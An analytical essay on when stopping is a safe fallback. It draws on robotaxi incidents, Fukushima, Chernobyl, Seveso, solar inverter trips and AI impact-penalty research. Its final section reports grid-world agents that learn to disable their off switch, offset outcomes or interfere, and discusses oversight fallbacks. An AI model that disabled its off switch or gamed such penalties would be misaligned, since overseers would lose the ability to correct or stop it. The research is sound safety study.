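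Other cases in the survey are similar. San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis blocked fire stations and repeatedly made unplanned stops in front of buses, light rail and streetcars. In Los Angeles, a delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine in 2025. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution rather than braking where they were, but the places they selected left them partly blocking traffic, including at a ramp.

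Each of these vehicles was stationary and unlikely to hit anything, but it endangered people who needed the road. A system that predicts only its own collisions would not account for that danger. Tandon and colleagues therefore want automated cars to recognise police officers and firefighters, understand gestures and spoken instructions, and accept remote guidance.

These abilities would help when one car blocks one fire engine, since a firefighter could wave it aside. They would help less after failures that require a fallback, because a car that has lost its cameras can't see a gesture, and remote guidance depends on staff who may already have hundreds of requests waiting. A simple way for firefighters to move a stopped car by hand would work in more of these situations, if they can release the brakes and turn the wheels.

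The survey is good evidence that such harms happen. It can't show how often they happen, because it gathers incidents from news reports, public hearings and official records. Cars that stop without trouble rarely make the news. Calculating a rate would require a count of all stops, or the total time cars spent stationary in a lane. Without either total, 10 reported obstructions could come from 20 stops or 200,000.

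Even with a rate, we could not tell whether stopping was the right choice, because the alternative might have been worse. A car that stopped near a shooting, for example, might otherwise have driven into the emergency scene. At least four of the 11 incidents in the survey's table about stopping involve cars that moved when they should have stopped or stayed where they were. In one, a car drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. In another, cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed power lines.

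### The car that should have stayed where it was

The most serious of these cases happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who then ended up under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved again to pull over and dragged her along.

Pulling over is usually the better fallback. It clears the lane, protects the passengers from traffic behind them and lets an ambulance through. Smith also expects a level 4 car to pull over when the vehicle and its surroundings allow it. But pulling over is safe only if the car can move without hurting anybody, which was impossible while the pedestrian was under it. Standing still in the traffic lane would have met none of the usual preferences for a stopping place, but it would have avoided the dragging.

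In the Cruise collision, the car dragged the pedestrian when it moved after stopping, but the case is easy to misread as one where the stop itself did the harm. The main text of Tandon and colleagues' survey describes a pedestrian pinned under a tyre by an automated car that classified the situation as unsafe and came to a sudden stop, "which in the end caused more harm". Their table describes a pedestrian dragged under an automated car after a human driver had hit her. If both passages refer to the Cruise collision, the main text wrongly attributes the additional harm to the stop.

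A collision also gives special reason to doubt a car's model of its surroundings. The sensors may be damaged, the software may have misclassified the impact, and a person who was in front of the car may now be underneath it, where the sensors may not reach. If the software can't identify what the car hit, or locate that person or object now, it has no good basis for treating the way to the kerb as clear.

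The older United Nations rules for lane keeping systems partly deal with this. After a collision, the system has to respond as national traffic rules require, for example by stopping, and ask the driver to take over. The driver can then get out and look. But while the rules ban the car from moving away without manual input after a minimum risk manoeuvre, they allow it to drive off automatically if it has come to a standstill during an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking to avoid a crash. Driving off makes sense if a child has run across the road and the road is clear again, but it would be dangerous if the child were under the car.

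A rule that a robotaxi must stay where it is after every collision could needlessly leave passengers in a fast lane after a light knock against a traffic cone. A more sensible rule would require positive evidence that nobody is near or under the car before it moves, such as a clear camera view or confirmation from somebody at the scene. Without that evidence, the car should stay put, even if it is blocking the road.

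### When the lane is the right place

There is a strong case for stopping in a traffic lane when traffic is slow or when the car can't detect enough of its surroundings to go anywhere else, though stopping there is sometimes a design failure.

The danger from behind is much smaller at low speed. At 60 km/h, a following car has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have at 130 km/h, and its driver has more time to react. In a traffic jam, drivers already expect the car ahead to stop. An in-lane stop is also short, easy to test, and doesn't require coordinating with traffic in the next lane. These are good reasons for the regulation to accept systems that can't change lanes, as long as they stay at or below 60 km/h.

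The speed of the surrounding traffic also matters. An automated car travelling at 60 km/h in a lane where others drive at 120 is an obstacle even before it stops. The system's low speed limit protects the car best when congestion or the road itself also slows the other traffic.

A car whose sensors have failed can either stay where it is and accept a known danger, or move without seeing. Suppose the car that hit a deer is in the middle lane. To reach the shoulder, it has to cross another lane that also carries 1,200 vehicles an hour. If these arrive at random and the car needs the lane to be clear for two seconds, it will get in somebody's way about half the time. Even if nine out of 10 of those drivers braked or swerved in time, the chance of a collision would be about 5%, close to the 6% for half an hour in the middle lane. The car would also have to find the edge of the road and avoid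 anybody standing on the shoulder, all without sensors. If help can arrive in less than half an hour, or if drivers react well to its hazard lights, it should stay in its lane.

The answer changes if the car is already in the slowest lane, because it then has no other traffic lane to cross and a shoulder is usually empty. The car may also have seen the shoulder clearly a second before it lost its sensors. If its software had stored a path to a clear stretch, the car could follow that path for the few seconds while the information is fresh, provided it can still measure its own movement. Like the setting of the hydraulic brake, the path has to be stored before the deer appears, and it becomes less reliable every second because other people may move into the space.

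## Reactors, chemical batches and power grids: processes that continue after a stop

A nuclear reactor or a tank of reacting chemicals can be dangerous after a stop because of what is inside it, whereas a car stopped in a traffic lane is in danger mainly from other vehicles. When the operator ends the chain reaction or stops heating the batch, another process goes on releasing heat. When a generator on a power grid stops, the harm occurs elsewhere on the grid, because the other generators have to carry its load.

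### Heat after the chain reaction ends

A reactor gets most of its heat from a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium nuclei release neutrons that split more nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them normally stops the chain reaction within seconds. But the fragments of nuclei that have already split are radioactive, and they keep giving off heat as they decay. Control rods have no effect on this decay heat.

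Let *P*₀ be the reactor's power before shutdown, *T* the time for which it ran at that power and *t* the time since shutdown, both in seconds. The decay heat *P* is then approximately

*P*/*P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2]

Raising a number to the power −0.2 means dividing 1 by its fifth root. Fifth roots grow very slowly, so the first term only halves when *t* becomes 32 times as long. A reactor that has produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year gives these values:

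| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 8 hours | 0.6% | 19 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW |

Over the first day after shutdown, the decay heat adds up to about nine minutes of full-power output, enough to boil away more than 700 tonnes of water already at boiling point.

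The constant 0.066 is roughly the share of an operating reactor's heat that comes from decay. ISO's *Nuclear energy — Light water reactors — Decay heat power in non-recycled nuclear fuels* gives this share as less than about 7%. Hokkaido University (2025) compared the formula, which it calls the Borst-Wheeler formula, with a detailed calculation that followed 1,300 fission products and 21 heavier nuclides. The two agreed well over the first ten days. The formula applies only from about one second after shutdown, because it gives an infinite value at *t* = 0.

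Shutting down a reactor is worthwhile, because a day later the cooling system has to remove only about 1/200 as much heat as before. But that is still 14 MW, and if the cooling system can't remove it, the fuel heats up until it melts.

### Fukushima: a shutdown that worked

When an earthquake struck Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running at full power. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, sensors detected the shaking and all three reactors shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the power lines to the site, and diesel generators started up to supply power instead.

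The largest tsunami wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake and ran up to a height of 14 to 15 m, but the sea walls could protect against only 5.5 m. The water disabled pumps, generators and electrical panels, and Units 1 to 5 lost all their alternating-current power. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, so the operators could no longer read the water level or pressure in the reactors of Units 1 and 2.

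Unit 1 had a cooling system, the isolation condenser, that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor condensed in tubes inside two tanks of cold water, and the condensed water ran back by gravity. The tanks held enough water for eight hours. Just before the wave arrived, the operators had closed a valve in the system because their procedures limited how fast the reactor could cool. When they tried to restart the condenser that evening, it did not respond. Other valves, inside the containment vessel, had apparently closed when the batteries failed.

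Unit 3 did better at first. A pump driven by the reactor's steam ran for about 20 hours, and an emergency system took over for another 14. The operators then switched that system off because they feared its turbine would break and release radioactive steam. They meant to use a low-pressure pump instead, but the relief valves needed to lower the pressure did not open.

Even Unit 5, which was not running when the earthquake struck, kept heating up until a relief valve opened ten hours after the power failed. Operators eventually connected it to a generator in Unit 6 that had survived the flood.

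The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi melted, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people. The IAEA distinguishes three basic safety functions of a nuclear plant: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. All six units controlled the chain reaction. *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by TEPCO, the station's operator, attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

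Four of the five premises behind a stop were true, but the reactors did not stay safe until help arrived. The designers had planned for eight hours without alternating current, assuming the batteries would work. The first truck with a mobile power supply reached the site in a little over six hours, but workers did not finish connecting a supply to Unit 1 until 15:30 the next day. Six minutes later, hydrogen from the damaged reactor exploded and wrecked the connection before anyone could use it.

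### The Chernobyl control rods

At Fukushima, the command to stop did what it should. At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, it probably first made the chain reaction stronger.

The control rods at Chernobyl had a length of neutron absorber with a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below it. When an operator raised a rod, the displacer moved into the space the absorber had left and kept out water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. Once the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7 m core, with 1.25 m of water above and below it.

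When such a rod moved down, its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. This strengthened the chain reaction in the lower part of the core, while the absorber was only entering at the top. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the upper and lower halves of the core were running almost independently just before the accident, so absorbing neutrons at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom. Full insertion took 18 seconds, so at a steady speed the first 1.25 m would take about three. In a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40, and the alarm for a rapid rise in power came at 01:23:43.

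The size of the effect depended on how power was distributed in the core and how the operators were running the reactor. It mattered that night because the operators had raised most of the rods. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that the reactor's margin just before the test was equivalent to eight control rods, although the procedures required at least 15. The operators may not have known this. The trip button could have passed a test run from an ordinary operating state.

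Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and announced changes to the design, but made none. The IAEA's advisers found that the view that the dangerous conditions would never occur had apparently been widespread.

It is still uncertain whether the rods started the disaster. The advisers write that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", but they list other possible triggers, such as a failing pump or a burst fuel channel. In the reactor's condition that night, more steam in the core meant more power, so either could have led to much the same accident. There is much better evidence that a stop command could strengthen the chain reaction than that the reactor would have survived without it.

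### A batch left over the weekend

Some chemical reactions release heat and speed up as they get hotter. A batch undergoing such a reaction cools down if it loses heat faster than it produces it, and otherwise runs away. Suppose a batch stands in a building at 20°C and loses 50 watts for every degree above that temperature. It produces 4,000 watts of heat at 180°C, and this output doubles with every further 10 degrees.

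- At 180°C it produces 4 kW and loses 8 kW, so it cools.
- At 190°C it produces 8 kW and loses 8.5 kW, so it still cools, but barely.
- At 200°C it produces 16 kW and loses 9 kW, so it heats up, faster and faster.

There is an unstable equilibrium just above 190°C, like that of the upright pendulum. Switching off the heating is a good fallback below this temperature but useless above it.

*Seveso* (Hailwood, 2016) describes a runaway reaction in a batch that seemed to have a wide safety margin. The ICMESA factory in Meda, near Milan, made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of a disinfectant, in a 10,000-litre reactor. The last steps were to distil off the solvent and then cool, or quench, the batch with a large excess of cold water. On Saturday 10 July 1976 the shift ended at 6 a.m. and the plant closed for the weekend, with only 15% of the solvent removed. The workers switched off the heating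 and the stirrer and left the batch as it was.

About six and a half hours later, a safety disc burst and the reactor's contents escaped. They contained TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin that forms in a side reaction at high temperatures. The cloud contaminated about 18 square kilometres, including parts of the town of Seveso, and the authorities eventually evacuated 736 people from the worst-affected zone.

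The runaway reaction needed about 220°C to start, but the batch was well below that at shutdown. Hailwood's article gives its temperature as 158°C in one place and 185°C in another. In 1981 the researcher Theofanous proposed an explanation for how the reaction started anyway. The reactor was only about a third full, and very hot steam had heated its upper walls to around 300°C. After the steam was off, these walls kept radiating heat onto the surface of the liquid. With the stirrer running, this heat would have spread through the whole batch. Stopping the stirrer contributed to the danger because a thin layer at the top could then reach 220 to 230°C, which experiments confirmed, and that was enough to start the reaction.

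The factory's procedures allowed workers to stop only before removing any solvent, or after removing all of it and quenching the batch. Prosecutors claimed, and nobody disputed, that the reactor had never before been left as the workers left it that morning. Hailwood considers it realistic to expect that somebody would one day stop part-way, given what the staff knew and how the factory worked.

Stopping a chemical process safely can require some equipment to keep running, as a 2012 shutdown at a Mitsui Chemicals plant in Japan shows. When the steam supply failed, an interlock (an automatic system that forces equipment into a set condition) replaced a reactor's air supply with nitrogen, turned on emergency cooling water and kept the stirrer going. About 70 minutes later, staff decided that the temperature had not fallen and released the interlock to return to the normal cooling water, which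 also stopped the stirrer. The upper part of the liquid had no cooling coil, so without stirring it slowly warmed while the lower part continued to cool. The reactor burst after about an hour and a half, killing one person and injuring 21.

Restarting isn't always safe either. At a Hoechst factory in Frankfurt in 1993, an operator combined two chemicals without stirring them, so the expected reaction didn't begin. About two hours later he started the stirrer, the chemicals reacted all at once, and the reactor released almost 10 tonnes of its contents. An interruption can have the same effect if a stirrer stops while the chemicals keep flowing in.

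### Solar plants that switched themselves off

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that a power grid needs. If the grid behaves abnormally, an inverter can protect itself by stopping its output. This does little harm if only one inverter stops. But the grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, so if many inverters stop together, the frequency of the alternating current falls and other generators have to replace the lost power.

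On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut fire in southern California spread towards an important group of power lines and caused 15 short circuits on them. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, examines the most serious one in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). At 11:45 the grid's protection equipment cleared this short circuit in about 0.04 seconds, but the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar power because the solar plants' inverters stopped in response to it. The short circuit itself had not disconnected any of the plants.

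A measurement error disconnected about 700 MW of solar power. The fault briefly distorted the voltage, and inverters misread this as a frequency of 57 Hz or less, when the normal value is 60 Hz. One cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.5 milliseconds at 57 Hz, a difference of less than a millisecond. The inverters were set to disconnect after 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, and then waited about five minutes before they could reconnect. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, and it fell that far only after the solar power had disconnected.

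Another 450 MW or so of the lost power came from inverters that stayed connected but paused their output because the voltage was too low. They took about two minutes to return to full output. In both cases the stop lasted thousands of times longer than the fault.

The inverters' makers had partly misunderstood the rules. The standard in force listed an instantaneous trip for frequencies of 57 Hz or less, and many makers believed that an inverter *must* disconnect at those frequencies. NERC wanted the standard to make clear that an inverter *may* disconnect at those frequencies if it needs to protect itself. It also recommended that inverters wait briefly before tripping on frequency, and that they resume output within five seconds after a pause.

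The grid had enough reserves that day to avoid a disaster, but the event is evidence of the danger that many machines, as in a fleet of robotaxis, will have the same reason to stop. NERC's report lists 11 such events up to May 2017. A fault in March 2024 caused the western grid to lose 1,046 MW of solar and wind power, according to *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a report from WECC, the region's reliability body.

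FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved a binding standard for "ride-through" in *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). Ride-through means that a plant "remains connected and continues to operate through voltage or frequency system disturbances". The standard specifies how long an inverter must stay on at each level of voltage and frequency, and restricts pauses in output. The inverter may stop outside those limits, and may disconnect if the voltage deviates more than four times within ten seconds.

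But staying connected can damage equipment, so the standard makes exceptions to protect hardware. Existing plants can also obtain exemptions if their equipment can't comply without replacement. Some companies told FERC that plants connected through high-voltage direct-current lines could overheat if they had to meet every requirement, and FERC asked NERC to consider this. Each exemption protects one plant but makes the grid slightly more likely to lose several plants at once, so FERC also wants a report on the combined effect.

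### Choosing what each device does when power fails

A process engineer could reply that none of this counts against good practice, because process safety doesn't assume that switching off is safe. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they ask what would happen at each stage of the process if a flow stopped, a temperature rose, a stirrer failed or the power went out. From the answers they work out which conditions are safe and how the plant can reach them. Only then do they decide what each device should do if it loses power or its signal.

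Some devices act when power is lost, as Westinghouse's brake did when it lost air pressure. Others need power to act, so they hold their position when it fails. For a heated batch that can run away, the choices might be as follows:

| Device | If its normal power fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heating valve | A spring closes it | The batch receives no more heat |
| Cooling valve | A spring opens it | Cooling water can keep flowing |
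| Feed valve | A spring closes it | Unreacted chemicals don't build up |
| Stirrer | Continues on a backup supply | Heat spreads and reaches the cooling coil |
| Valve that drops the batch into cold water | Holds its position, with a backup supply to open it | A brief power cut doesn't destroy a batch that is under control |

So "off" means something different for each device, and some devices should not be off. The last row is debatable. If a batch could run away within minutes, it might be better for the valve to open whenever power fails, even though the factory would lose some batches.

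Sometimes no default valve position is right in every case. At Fukushima, the valves on Unit 1's isolation condenser held their position if the alternating current failed, but the ones inside the containment vessel closed if their controls lost battery power. Closing such a valve is sensible if a pipe has broken, because it keeps radioactive steam inside. But Unit 1 needed those pipes for cooling, which stopped when the valves closed. The designer has to judge in advance which situation is more likely or more harmful.

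The engineers' reply is right, but it means that stopping does need a model, because a hazard analysis is a model of what the plant will do after a stop. That model can be incomplete. According to the IAEA, the analyses for Fukushima did not show how vulnerable the plant was to flooding. The operator had made trial calculations of a tsunami about as high as the one that hit, but it took no additional measures while it evaluated the calculations further.

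A hazard analysis can be useful without being complete. Nobody in 1976 understood how a hot wall could set off the batch at Seveso, but the procedure of quenching it with water would probably have prevented the accident anyway. A large excess of cold water cools the whole batch far below the temperature at which it runs away, wherever the heat comes from. Quenching takes more work than switching off the stirrer and leaving the batch, but it depends on fewer assumptions about the chemistry.

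## Inaction as the zero point for measuring harm

At Seveso, leaving the batch alone caused the harm, even though quenching it would have changed the batch far more. Some AI researchers nevertheless measure harm from a zero point at which an agent does nothing. They compare what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if it hadn't, and call the difference its impact.

Impact measures address a common problem with rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot earns a reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. The reward leaves out the vase, so the robot knocks it over to save a second. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need penalties for scratched tables, spilled paint and everything else that could go wrong. An impact penalty is meant to cover all of these at once. At every step, the agent receives

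task reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state that designers use as a reference for measuring the agent's effects. The distance *d* measures how much the current state differs from the baseline, and *β* sets how large the penalty for that difference is.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts breaking the vase, which the robot can avoid, with breaking eggs, which it must do to make an omelette. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for breaking something and 1 point for the time it takes to walk around the vase, and gains 50 points for making an omelette. It then walks around the vase but still breaks the eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would rule out the omelette.

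### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. If the agent is penalised for departing from the starting state, it has an incentive to take the dish away, because that state can't be restored once the person has eaten the sushi. This behaviour is called interference. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as baseline, the score fell to 0 under two of the three distance measures.

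The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen, and it scored close to 1. But this baseline creates another bad incentive. In a second grid world, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty continues at every step while the vase is whole. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Agents with these versions scored 0, while the agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

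*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized only once for saving the vase, when it collects the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, every penalty with this baseline did well on both the sushi and vase tasks.

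| Baseline | Compared with the world if the agent... | Bad incentive | What someone has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | had frozen everything at the start | Interference | Nothing |
| Inaction | had never acted | Offsetting | Everything since the start, without the agent |
| Stepwise inaction | had skipped its last action | Neither of these | One step, or more if effects are delayed |

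The starting-state baseline is the only one that needs no prediction, because it counts every change in the world as the agent's doing. The other two baselines exclude changes that would have happened anyway, and identifying those changes takes a dynamics model.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight values of *β* for each penalty in each grid world, using a score hidden from the agent. A score of 0 after such tuning is strong evidence of a bad incentive, but a score near 1 is weaker evidence that the penalty would work in practice, because a designer who could compute the hidden score would not need an impact penalty.

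### Measuring the distance

The distance *d* has to distinguish large effects from small ones. If it measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, it fails to do this when the agent has to do something irreversible. In a third grid world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. After pushing it right, the agent can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither push is fully reversible. Both therefore receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent chose the corner with all three baselines.

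Relative reachability solves this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the highest expected value of *γ* to the power *N*, where *N* is the number of steps from state *x* to state *y* and *γ* is at most 1. It is 0 if the agent cannot get from *x* to *y*. The distance is then the average, over all states *s*, of

max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

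Suppose there are 100 states and *γ* is 1, so *R* is 1 for every state the agent can be sure of reaching. If the agent could reach all 100 from the baseline, a push into the corner that leaves 40 reachable gets a penalty of 0.6, and a push to the right that leaves 95 reachable gets a penalty of 0.05. With this measure, the agent took the longer path.

Attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues' method, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, which needn't have anything to do with the task. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most of auxiliary reward *i* that the agent can still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and write ∅ for the null action. The penalty is

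penalty(*s*, *a*) = sum over all *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent's reward is the task reward minus *λ* × penalty/scale. *λ* weights the penalty, as *β* does, and the scale is usually the sum of all the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and in the box world as few as five were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. This supports their idea that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals usually stays able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. But the result comes from very small worlds, where one irreversible mistake affects a large share of what the agent could do.

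The two measures also differ in what they count as a change. Relative reachability counts only losses, since the maximum with 0 removes every gain. Turner and colleagues also count gains, to penalize an agent for disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling the switch gains it abilities compared with the baseline, and a measure that counts only losses does not penalize this. In Krakovna and colleagues' test with an off switch and the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for every difference left it alone.

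### Where a model enters

Krakovna and colleagues define the null action as one with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Calculating its effect requires a function *I*(*s*), which gives the state that follows *s* when the agent does nothing. This function describes how the whole environment changes, including belts, diners and other drivers.

One step of *I* is often too little. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole, so there is little to charge. When it breaks, it also breaks in the stepwise baseline, because skipping only the latest action would not have saved it. The agent therefore has to compare two inaction rollouts, which are the predicted sequences of states if it takes only the null action from a given state on. One starts from the state after its action and the other from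 the baseline. If *V*(*s*) is the value attainable from state *s*, the value of a rollout is

*RV*(*s*) = (1 − *γ*) × *V*(*s*) + *γ* × *RV*(*I*(*s*))

In a static environment, where nothing changes unless the agent acts, *I*(*s*) is *s* and *RV*(*s*) equals *V*(*s*), so there is no need to predict the effects of inaction. In every other environment, calculating *RV*(*s*) requires knowing *I*. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of *I* and left learning it to later work. Their method of calculating rollouts also requires an environment without randomness, so they could not report results for the stepwise baseline on the off-switch test, which has randomness.

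Measuring harm against inaction requires even more prediction in random environments. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test environment built on the Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. To measure an agent's side effects, it compares 1,000 states sampled from the world in which the agent acted with 1,000 from a copy run without the agent. Where cells appear at random, two runs without any agent still differ by roughly 10% of the average number of random cells, so doing nothing has a measured impact above zero purely because of sampling. The method also requires a copy of the world that can be run without the agent, which a robot in a real kitchen does not have.

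An agent can avoid a built-in model by learning the value of the null action. Turner and colleagues tested this approach with Model-free AUP, which uses Q-learning to estimate *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅) for each of 30 auxiliary rewards. To learn these values, the agent has to try the null action in the states it will evaluate. It acted at random for its first 4,000 episodes and partly at random for another 2,000. With five actions to choose from and up to 20 steps in an episode, that is as many as 16,000 null actions in the fully random phase alone. This is harmless in a grid world, but a car learning the same way on real roads would repeatedly have to stop steering in bends.

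The learned version also fails when the effects of inaction take time. In Turner and colleagues' test of correction, the agent is switched off for good unless it disables the switch within two steps. With an auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and *γ* = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − *γ*) = 250, and doing nothing for one step first is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would give 250. The learned value of doing nothing is correct for a one-step pause, but it assumes that the agent acts as well as it can afterwards.

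The version that used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead left the switch alone and passed the other four tests. Model-free AUP also passed those four but disabled the switch. This difference matters for a fallback because a system that no longer trusts its model may have to do nothing for much longer than one step.

### A car entering a bend

In all these tests, an agent that does nothing does no damage of its own. Suppose instead that the agent is driving a car into a bend, and that a time step is long enough for the car to leave the road if the agent does nothing. There is one auxiliary goal, such as being able to make a delivery later. Its attainable value is

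- 0 after the null action, because the car crashes
- 10 after careful steering
- 4 after steering that forces another car off the road, because the wreck blocks most of the way

| Baseline and distance | Charge for careful steering | Charge for forcing the other car off |
|---|---|---|
| Null action, counting every difference | 10 | 4 |
| Null action, counting only losses | 0 | 0 |
| Null action, at the end of an inaction rollout | 0 | 0 |
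| Competent driver, either way of counting | 0 | 6 |

If the penalty counts every difference, careful steering gets the largest penalty because its outcome differs most from the crash. Suppose either way of steering earns a task reward of 10 and crashing earns 0. The agent then receives 10 − 10*β* for careful steering, 10 − 4*β* for forcing the other car off the road and 0 for doing nothing. For any positive *β*, careful steering scores lower than forcing the other car off, so the agent never chooses it. The agent does best to force the other car off when *β* is below 2.5 and to crash when *β* is above 2.5.

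If the measure counts only losses relative to inaction, it no longer penalises careful steering. But it doesn't penalise forcing the other car off the road either, because doing nothing would lead to a crash, and even a blocked road is better than that. The agent will therefore force the other car off if doing so saves a second.

Rollouts don't fix this problem. After one step of steering, each predicted sequence continues with null actions, so the car leaves the road a step later in every branch. If the agent compares only the ends of the rollouts, as Turner and colleagues do, both charges are 0. If it uses the formula for *RV* with *γ* = 0.9 and counts every difference, the charges are 1 and 0.4, smaller than before but still in the wrong order.

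Turner and colleagues' scaling can inflate the penalties because it divides them by the value attainable after the null action. Their auxiliary rewards are positive, so this value is slightly above 0 even if the car crashes. If it is 0.1, the penalty is 9.9/0.1 = 99 for careful steering and 39 for forcing the other car off the road. They also let designers divide by the penalty for a mild action instead, but in the bend the designers would first have to find an action that counts as mild when the baseline is a crash.

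Shorter time steps help when the designers don't use rollouts. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the car can recover after a single null action, so the attainable value after it is close to 10, and the penalties are about 0 and 6, as they should be. But this works because the comparison is now with a driver who hesitates briefly and then drives well. If the designers add rollouts to catch delayed effects, the car crashes in every branch again.

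Counting gains kept agents from disabling their off switch, but it also puts a high penalty on careful steering. In both cases, inaction would end everything the agent could do, and its action prevents this. The penalty doesn't reflect that people want the car to escape the crash but do not want the agent to escape the switch, so somebody has to supply that information.

Researchers have known about the problem since they first discussed impact penalties. In 2016 they pointed out that a robot carrying a heavy box is not being passive if it suddenly stops. A 2017 paper, which introduced the grid world with the box, warned that the inaction baseline causes trouble when the result of inaction is bad, although doing nothing is safe in the paper's own environments. Krakovna and colleagues described a car on a winding road that would crash at any moment if the driver did nothing, so the agent would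 not be penalized for spilling coffee in it. Wainwright and Eckersley observed that an agent with a stepwise baseline might take its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive option.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make this point in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, under the heading "Inaction Baselines are not Always Safe". A baseline set at the starting state can also fail, they add, for instance if the agent takes over from a human while the car is already moving. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the problem to any task with a series of actions where a sudden interruption does harm. These arguments all rest on examples, but they need no experiment because the examples follow from the definition of the penalty once inaction leads to a crash.

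### If nobody carries out the baseline

A defender of the inaction baseline could reply that inaction is only a point of comparison, so it can be useful without being safe. We can compare what a self-driving car does with what would happen if it stopped steering, without ever having it stop. Similarly, sea level is a useful zero point for heights even in places where nobody would want to stand at sea level.

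Changing the baseline can change which action the agent chooses. In the bend, replacing the null action with a competent driver as the baseline lowers the penalty for careful steering from 10 to 0 and raises the penalty for doing nothing from 0 to 10. The agent chooses the action with the lower penalty, so it now steers instead of doing nothing. Its choice would stay the same if the new baseline added the same amount to every penalty, as moving the zero of a height scale does to every height.

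The agent may also end up carrying out the baseline. Under the stepwise version, the penalty for the null action is always zero, which Turner and colleagues list as an advantage. Doing nothing is therefore the agent's best option whenever *λ* is high enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high *λ* and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. This is sensible for the cleaning robot, whose first versions will stand still, but the first versions of the car will crash. Lindner and colleagues add that with fixed-size steps, the designer might jump straight from a *λ* that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour.

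In some designs, the agent deliberately carries out the baseline action. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system in which several weaker overseers score a stronger agent's actions. The penalty for an action depends on how far its scores differ from those of a baseline action, and the agent falls back on that baseline when the overseers' signals indicate a need for caution. They call the baseline a "canonical safe fallback and reference point for measuring deviation". It may be the action that does least harm by some known measure, the one on which the overseers' scores vary least, or simply doing nothing. Choosing the least harmful action requires knowledge of harm in each situation. If the baseline is doing nothing, the method is only as safe as inaction is in the state where the overseers object.

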